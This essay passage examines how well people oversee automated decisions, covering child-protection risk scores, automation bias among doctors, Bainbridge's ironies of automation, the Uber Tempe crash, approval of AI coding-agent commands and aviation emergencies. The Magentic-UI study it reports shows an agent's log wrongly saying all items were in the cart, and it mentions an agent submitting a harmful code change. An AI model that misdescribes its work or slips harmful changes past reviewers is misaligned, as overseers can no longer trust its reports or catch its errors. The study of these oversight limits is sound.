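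The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the data more carefully in another paper with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The fault did not affect calls at random, and the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those for calls with the same correct score but no error. The odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Staff were therefore catching real risks that the score had understated.

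The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. The reanalysis found only 41 calls with a mistaken flag, so the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and its difference from 66 per cent could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis also found that staff tended to investigate these calls, and that those investigations found less than similar ones did. This hints at automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, but 41 cases are too few to confirm it.

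The flag also made it harder to disagree, since a call worker who wanted to dismiss the call had to persuade a supervisor. Something similar may happen in bail courts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, apparently by making leniency less risky for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if things go wrong.

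Hotline staff could correct a score without knowing that the tool was faulty, because they had heard the caller's account and could check the family's history in the original records, which were still correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with a score from the start would do as well. They also note that displaying the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

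This early study of a simple tool mostly measures whether staff followed a wrong score. It can't show whether the score made children safer.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) measured children's safety directly in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned families to two groups. The teams could look up a risk score for only one group. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

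Teams did not have to consult the score, but the notes show that they did at least 73 per cent of the time. The formula used only past records, mainly the family's history with child protection, and did not include the new allegation.

The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. There were about 13 injury admissions per 100 children with the score and about 17 without it, a fall of 21 per cent. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse and neglect also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the equivalent figure was just under 5 times in 100. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. The fall seemed greatest among the children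 who came to most harm. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index was 60 per cent lower with the score, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the corresponding children in the other group, and when they did investigate, they found injuries in about 11 per cent of children instead of 6 per cent. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

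Notes from the teams' discussions may help explain how the score helped even though the teams didn't follow it. With the score available, teams more often mentioned who had custody, whether there were other children, and what had changed recently. Almost all of the improvement was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. This fits the evidence, but the trial wasn't designed to separate the effect of the number from the effect of reminding people to consider the past.

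### Would the formula have done better alone?

The trial compared professionals who had a risk score with professionals who did not. The formula did not make the decisions in any group, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore used a simulation to estimate what the formula would have achieved.

They took the children whose teams had no score and supposed that the county had investigated the 30 per cent with the highest scores. If the team and the formula would have made the same choice, the child's actual hospital record gave the outcome. If the team had investigated a child whom the formula would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the formula. The remaining children were those whom the team had passed over but the formula would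 have investigated. For them, the simulated level of harm was

max(y − R, H),

where y is the harm that actually occurred, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index, that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

For any realistic value of R, children did better when people decided with the help of the score than when the formula decided alone, though the difference was small enough to be chance, and the paper calls the two "statistically indistinguishable". Because the assumptions favour the formula, the true difference could be larger. But this formula ignores the allegation, and one that took it into account might do better.

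They also looked at children with the highest score, 20, whom teams had decided not to investigate. When teams hadn't seen the scores, these children later came to far more harm than average (almost 0.6 standard deviations more), so a rule requiring an investigation for every child who scored 20 would probably have helped some of them. When teams had seen the scores, the difference was only 0.1 standard deviations. The rule would have achieved much less in that group because the teams had already found most of the children it was meant to protect.

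### Why caseworkers set a score aside

Hospital records and decisions don't show what people think when they see a score they disagree with. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Some of the teams had a tool much like the one in the other Colorado county, also with scores from 1 to 20.

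Caseworkers welcomed a score that matched their own view and never questioned it. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, because they had to answer yes or no and a middling score didn't support either answer. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home. This could have helped, but nobody discussed it.

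When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering the case. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events and to certain facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The formula had no information about the new report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a step-parent had moved in. Some caseworkers also mistakenly expected the parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the formula didn't use them.

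A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, involving alleged physical abuse, a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that the team had dismissed ambiguous injuries too quickly. In the other, the team responded to a score of 20 by alerting colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report about the child. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant link between score and decision. But the sample was small, and the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

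The study didn't follow the children, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether the caseworkers were right. The tool may still have been useful, even though scores and decisions were only weakly linked. In Grimon and Mills's trial, high scores didn't lead to more investigations either, yet the children did better. One possible reason for the difference is when the teams saw the score. In Douglas County, they looked at it after an initial discussion, when they had already reached a view. In the other county, they saw it after someone had read out the allegation and before they discussed the case. Neither Colorado study compared the two arrangements. Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in other fields that asked people to decide before seeing a recommendation.

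### Why bail and child protection might differ

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The bail study compared the formula alone with judges who had a score, while the Colorado trial compared teams with and without a score. Both results could hold in the same place, since a score may improve people's decisions but still leave them worse than the formula's. Only the trial's simulation makes the same comparison as the bail study, and its result is the least certain part of the trial.

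The studies also measured the quality of decisions differently. Angelova and colleagues used misconduct, the outcome their formula was built to predict. Grimon and Mills used hospital visits, although their formula predicted removal from home, so the people in Colorado had more room to do better than the formula. The difference in results may also reflect real differences in the work, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

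One is private information, relevant facts that the person has and the formula lacks, like the professor's broken leg. Child protection staff have a great deal of it. The allegation is often the most important fact, and neither of the Colorado formulas used it, so a child with no history gets a low score even if the caller gives a clear account of sexual abuse. Bail judges had much less to add, because they usually decided before the hearing, from a report that the formula had already partly taken into account.

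This explanation has been tested the most. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which an algorithm's predictions led radiologists to more correct decisions on average only when they also had contextual information. The bail and child protection studies did not vary people's information in this way, so their evidence is less direct. The bail evidence is that the better judges beat a model of their own decisions. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of advisers at Georgia State University, who used computer alerts to help students at risk of dropping out. The test was whether students with the same recorded facts had different outcomes depending on the advice they received. If they did not, the advisers could not have been making useful choices based on anything outside the records. Five kinds of advice passed, and Schechtman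 and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information outside the records. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. But passing does not prove that advisers used such information, because students may also do better if the advice is good for everyone.

Having private information isn't enough. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, and most used the additional details badly.

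Another explanation is that people pursue goals the formula doesn't measure. Angelova and colleagues tested this for bail and found little support for it. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the formula. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

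In child protection, other goals may matter more than visiting the children most likely to be removed. A high score means that removal is likely, but another visit may not help. Of the Colorado children with the highest score, 30 per cent had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. A team that wants to visit where it would do most good will sometimes choose a child with a lower score. Grimon and Mills think the teams they studied did this, but they inferred it from the results and did not test it separately.

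Staff may also care about treating groups fairly. In Allegheny County, staff investigated 62 per cent of calls involving Black children and 53 per cent of other calls, a gap of 9 points. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the gap would have been 15 points if the tool had made the decisions. The smaller gap doesn't show that staff were trying to be fair, and they were no more likely to override the score for one group than for the other.

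The third explanation, group discussion, is the least tested. A bail judge decides alone, whereas the Colorado teams had to agree, so one member could question another's hunch. Grimon and Mills didn't compare the teams with people deciding alone. They found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but no clear difference in children's safety, and team size on a given day wasn't random. The other cases also suggest that discussion isn't the full explanation. Allegheny's call workers corrected many low scores without a team, and the teams in Douglas County often used their discussions to explain a score away.

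## Why do human reviewers miss the machine's errors?

Staff on the Allegheny County hotline had information of their own, which let them catch many of the scores that were too low. Many organisations rely on a similar check, called a "human in the loop", in which a person must approve, or can change, an automated decision before it takes effect. For this to work, the reviewer has to be paying attention when an error comes, know the work well enough to recognise it, and have time and some evidence besides the machine's output. Automation tends to weaken all of these conditions.

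### Deferring to a wrong answer

Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard diagnostic categories. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

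| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little reason to employ experienced radiologists. Experience mattered when the machine was wrong, but even then the experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. The percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals, partly because a product used there would probably make fewer errors.

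Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. If they also averaged 84.9 per cent on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, they averaged only about 62 per cent on the other three.

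Neither experiment included doctors working without advice, so part of each gap may come from the loss of useful help. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved decisions, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than the baseline.

Deferring to a machine that is usually right is itself a rule of thumb, and often a good one. Automation bias occurs when reviewers follow this rule and miss a case where the machine is wrong.

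### A machine that gets steadily worse

Reviewers may fail to notice even when a machine breaks down. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent.

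At the start, the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so they could be right only by disagreeing with it. They were right in more than half of the cases. Yet only six of them (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked them directly.

These figures imply that some physicians repeatedly corrected the AI without concluding that it was failing. Even if the 18 who noticed had classified every sound correctly in the last block, the other 30 must have correctly rejected the AI's advice about a third of the time. They may have treated each disagreement as an isolated case, much as Australia's welfare department treated the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. It is hard to notice a change in the error rate when reviewing one case at a time.

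The study also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which reviewers have to form a view before seeing the machine's answer, and found that it did not improve performance. In the final block, physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 participants, so this difference could be due to chance, and the result is stronger evidence that the remedy didn't help than that it did harm.

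One possible reason is that forming an opinion first protects reviewers from the machine's errors only if they trust that opinion. The caseworkers in Douglas County also formed a view first and rarely changed it, but they knew about an allegation that the formula had never received. A physician who is unsure about a faint murmur may have no such reason to think the machine has missed something.

The experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. This may have made the cases harder even without the AI, so deference to the AI may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

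### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Experiments need plenty of errors, but a good machine in ordinary use makes few, and people struggle to keep watching for rare faults. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice if the alarm fails, and operators don't check a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

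Reviewers miss errors partly because they are bored and partly because careful checking seems to achieve so little. Suppose that one in a thousand of a machine's decisions is harmful, and that checking each one properly takes 20 seconds. The reviewer then spends more than five and a half hours checking for every harmful decision. Like Palme's night watchman, the reviewer finds that nearly every check was unnecessary.

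On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, a reasonable rule of thumb that failed in this case. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

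With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take control. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash it could no longer prevent.

The operator was looking down at her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

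The operator's experience is a more likely explanation than the half-hour limit, since the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the show was already playing when the trip began. She had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system in control. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", or inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Its report says humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures.

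Uber had made itself dependent on that capacity. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video recordings of the operators. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during self-driving tests, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

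The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a machine can make its reviewer less useful. In an invented example, a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and its reviewer catches eight, leaving two. An improved version makes two errors, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only a fifth of them, leaving 1.6 on average. This is slightly safer than before, but a manager who assumes the reviewer still catches 80 per cent will expect only 0.4 errors to get through, a quarter of the true number.

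### The hardest tasks and no practice

Bainbridge's best-known argument, about skill, is that automation removes the easy parts of people's work and leaves the hard ones. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. People must do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually includes taking over when the system fails.

Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for the hard parts of the job. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level by hand with few movements, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. People usually take over after something has already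 gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People can quickly recall what they use often, and classroom teaching doesn't stick without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

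Similarly, one of the 12 regular users of generative AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described their coding skills as "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This is one person's impression, not a measurement. The mammogram experiment gives firmer evidence that expertise matters, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others. However, it did not test whether relying on AI erodes that expertise.

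Bainbridge went further and called the human monitor's task impossible. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than people, then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right. The person can't follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This argument is strong for decisions that depend on speed and many variables, but weaker where a person can see that a result is absurd without calculating anything. For example, a physician could spot MYCIN's mistake about cholera without reproducing its reasoning.

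### Too little time to judge

Before automation, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information. They have time to work out what is wrong if the plant can safely run for several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that standard, Uber's plan for Tempe was unsound even with an attentive operator, because the operator had about one second to deal with an emergency that the software had only just recognised.

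Deadlines have a milder version of the same effect. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, "because I just need to get it done". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Some proposed systems would learn from a user's past approvals what to permit in future, so they could start permitting things the user had approved only out of tiredness.

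But pressure doesn't always make people more compliant. Bainbridge quotes an earlier study in which people left most of the work to the computer when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy.

### Seeing only what the machine shows

Even an attentive, skilled and unhurried reviewer can miss an error when their only evidence comes from the machine. In an industrial plant, automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is out of control. An AI agent can hide an error by describing its work incorrectly.

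Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs each step. One participant had the agent order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed a log entry that all three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In another task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together reached the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts.

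The agent's full log was too long and repetitive to check comfortably, but summaries also caused problems. In later tests, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident than before that the agent was right. Each test had only 12 participants, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

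According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and showing them the reasons for its decision sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

A machine's output can also distort how reviewers interpret evidence they gather independently. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors assessed a treatment for an invented disease. An AI had wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as less sensitive, and it recommended more doses for the first group. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled as highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the other experiment, where the treatment had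 no effect.

The lead author, Aranzazu Viñas, attributes this partly to causal illusion, the false belief that one event causes another. If some patients would recover without treatment, doctors who give one group more treatment will see more recoveries after treatment in that group. The article's term for the mistake, "professional laziness", seems unfair, because the way the AI distributed the doses could mislead even a doctor who looked at every result.

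### Approving what an AI agent does

AI coding agents combine these problems. An agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and a long session can involve hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of them. That figure alone is little evidence that users miss errors, since most of the commands are probably safe.

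Anthropic therefore tested whether people would stop a command that was not. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, without telling them what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each command in the user's place. The published totals imply this breakdown:

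| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. If a command had needed approval from both, the testers would have stopped only six dangerous commands beyond the 937 that the classifier blocked. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Part of that decline may be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

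Anthropic published these results in support of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block a safe one. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is very low for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

Human reviewers miss errors partly because permission requests show a command but not what it will do to the user's files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 problem reports in that study, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared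 with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, although some of those rejections may reflect taste more than the discovery of an error.

People also check finished work poorly when nothing prompts them to look harder. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran general tests that could not have exposed the particular defect, though a supervisor might easily have mistaken this testing for effective review. Some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

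These results support Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. One interviewee said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". Reviewers can also catch problems that nobody planted as a test. In 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project.

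### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015 after five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and were paid based on accuracy. Several of the experiments used forecasts of how well business students had done. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

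The participants here and in the experiments on automation bias were in different positions, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and his co-authors showed people the model's mistakes. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may never find out, and so has no reason to trust the machine less. Reviewers may therefore rely too much on a machine whose errors stay hidden and too little on one whose errors they have seen, even if the second machine is better.

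According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors often dismiss a machine's correct suggestions that conflict with their own first impression and accept incorrect ones that agree with it. A doctor who makes both mistakes could still agree with the machine at a rate that looks reasonable overall.

Checking a computer's output can hurt performance even when the reviewer is conscientious. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious therefore won't help unless it also helps them tell good output from bad.

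## Who should have the last word in an emergency?

Telling good output from bad is hardest in an emergency, when a person may have only minutes or seconds to check whether the machine is right. Three well-documented emergencies support different answers about who should have the last word. In 1983 a Soviet officer disbelieved a missile warning and was right. In 1993 an airliner's computers delayed its braking on a wet runway, against the pilots' wishes. In 2002 a crew acted against an automatic collision-avoidance system, and 71 people died.

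### The missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe. That night a panel in the bunker lit up with the word "LAUNCH". According to Boing Boing's *The story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet missile commander*, the panel rated the report as highly reliable. The system then reported four more missiles.

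The number of missiles looked too low to Petrov, who expected from his training and his own logic that an American first strike would involve hundreds, the Sun Journal reports. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later told The Washington Post, in an interview quoted in a document at the National Security Archive. He also distrusted the satellites. The more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today, but this was weak evidence at first, because the radar could not have picked up the missiles until some minutes after launch. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

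Petrov therefore knew something about war that the system couldn't take into account. The satellites gave him information he couldn't get himself, since nobody in the bunker could see an American missile base.

A calculation shows how much his background knowledge could matter. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it × P(alarm if attack) ÷ P(alarm if no attack).

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any one night is 1 in 10,000, that a real attack always sets off the alarm, and that a false alarm happens on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 10. Now suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with only a few missiles, while false alarms never show more than a few. If the alarm shows only a few missiles, the odds drop to about 1 to 500. These figures are invented, and Petrov had no real ones to use. His reasoning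 could also have failed, because an accidental launch or a strike aimed only at the Soviet leadership might have involved just a few missiles.

Petrov had little time to check the system. A full check would have taken ten minutes, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five, largely on a guess. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed but had not.

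Much of this was luck. Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and another officer might have had a different feeling. The false alarm also showed implausibly few missiles, which was Petrov's main reason for doubting it. If the same sunlight had looked like 200 launches, the number would have been a reason to believe the warning. In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, he said that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

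It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. In some versions of the story, he kept the warning from his superiors and so prevented a nuclear war. But according to Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone to general staff headquarters automatically, so he could influence only whether the staff there believed it. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article praising Petrov's judgement, questioned the popular version on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), though he admitted that he did not know what had really happened either. He thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly. The satellites could only report a launch, and other people would still have had to order a retaliation.

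### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The pilot in command and one passenger died.

An airliner has three main ways of slowing down after it lands. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. The wheel brakes do the rest. Spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air, where they could make an aircraft drop or go out of control, so the A320's computers allowed them only when sensors indicated that it was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions and the recorded times:

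| | Condition | Seconds from first contact until it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Each main landing-gear leg carries at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both legs are turning at more than 72 knots | 11 |
| Thrust reversers | Each main leg carries at least 6,300 kg | 14 |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs are turning fast enough | About 13 |

These conditions are a rule of thumb for being on the ground. An aircraft normally rests on both legs after landing and its wheels spin, but the landing at Warsaw was an exception. Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew came in faster than usual, and they banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The aircraft touched down lightly on its right leg. It was moving so fast that the wings still carried much of its weight, and the left leg did not register contact for another nine seconds. Water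 on the runway had probably also kept the tyres from gripping. In those nine seconds the aircraft used 755 metres of runway, leaving 1,275 metres.

The pilots tried the wheel brakes straight away and set the reverser levers to full after four seconds, with no effect. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers from the cockpit. The brakes had an alternative mode, but to use it the pilots would have had to switch off the anti-skid system on a wet runway.

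Would the aircraft have stopped without the delay? Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, argues that nobody can judge how much a computer's behaviour mattered in an accident like this without numbers. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate. An aircraft moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² ÷ 2a

to stop. After the left leg touched down, the aircraft slowed from 79 to 37 metres per second over the remaining 1,275 metres, which is an average of about 1.9 metres per second, per second. At that rate, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, 87 metres per second. It had 2,030 metres left at that point, so it might just have stopped, though braking on a wet runway varies too much for anyone to be sure.

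The investigators concluded that the crew's decisions caused the accident and that the design limited what the crew could do. The excess speed had lengthened the ground run by around 40 per cent. Part of that speed came from a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could have seen the wind on a cockpit display. The control tower, using delayed data, had reported a wind coming partly from ahead. The pilots discussed the change in the wind but landed anyway. Even after touching down so far along the runway, they could have taken off again for another attempt.

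The pilots could see that they were running out of runway, which the locking rule didn't take into account. But the sensors correctly detected that the left leg was not bearing weight, while the pilots wrongly thought both legs were firmly down. The pilots had nine seconds to work out why the aircraft wasn't slowing, but before that they had about two minutes to notice the tailwind.

The investigators asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would let pilots deploy the spoilers and reversers regardless of what the sensors indicated. It would have helped at Warsaw, but a pilot who used it by mistake in the air could cause the accident that the lock is meant to prevent. Improving the rule, for example by requiring less weight on each leg, might be less risky.

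### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near the German town of Überlingen. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also had TCAS, a system that uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to predict collisions. The computers on the two aircraft then coordinate their instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

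BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic nearby |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin the descent. At the same moment, TCAS tells them to climb and tells the Boeing's crew to descend |
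| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's co-pilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
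| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
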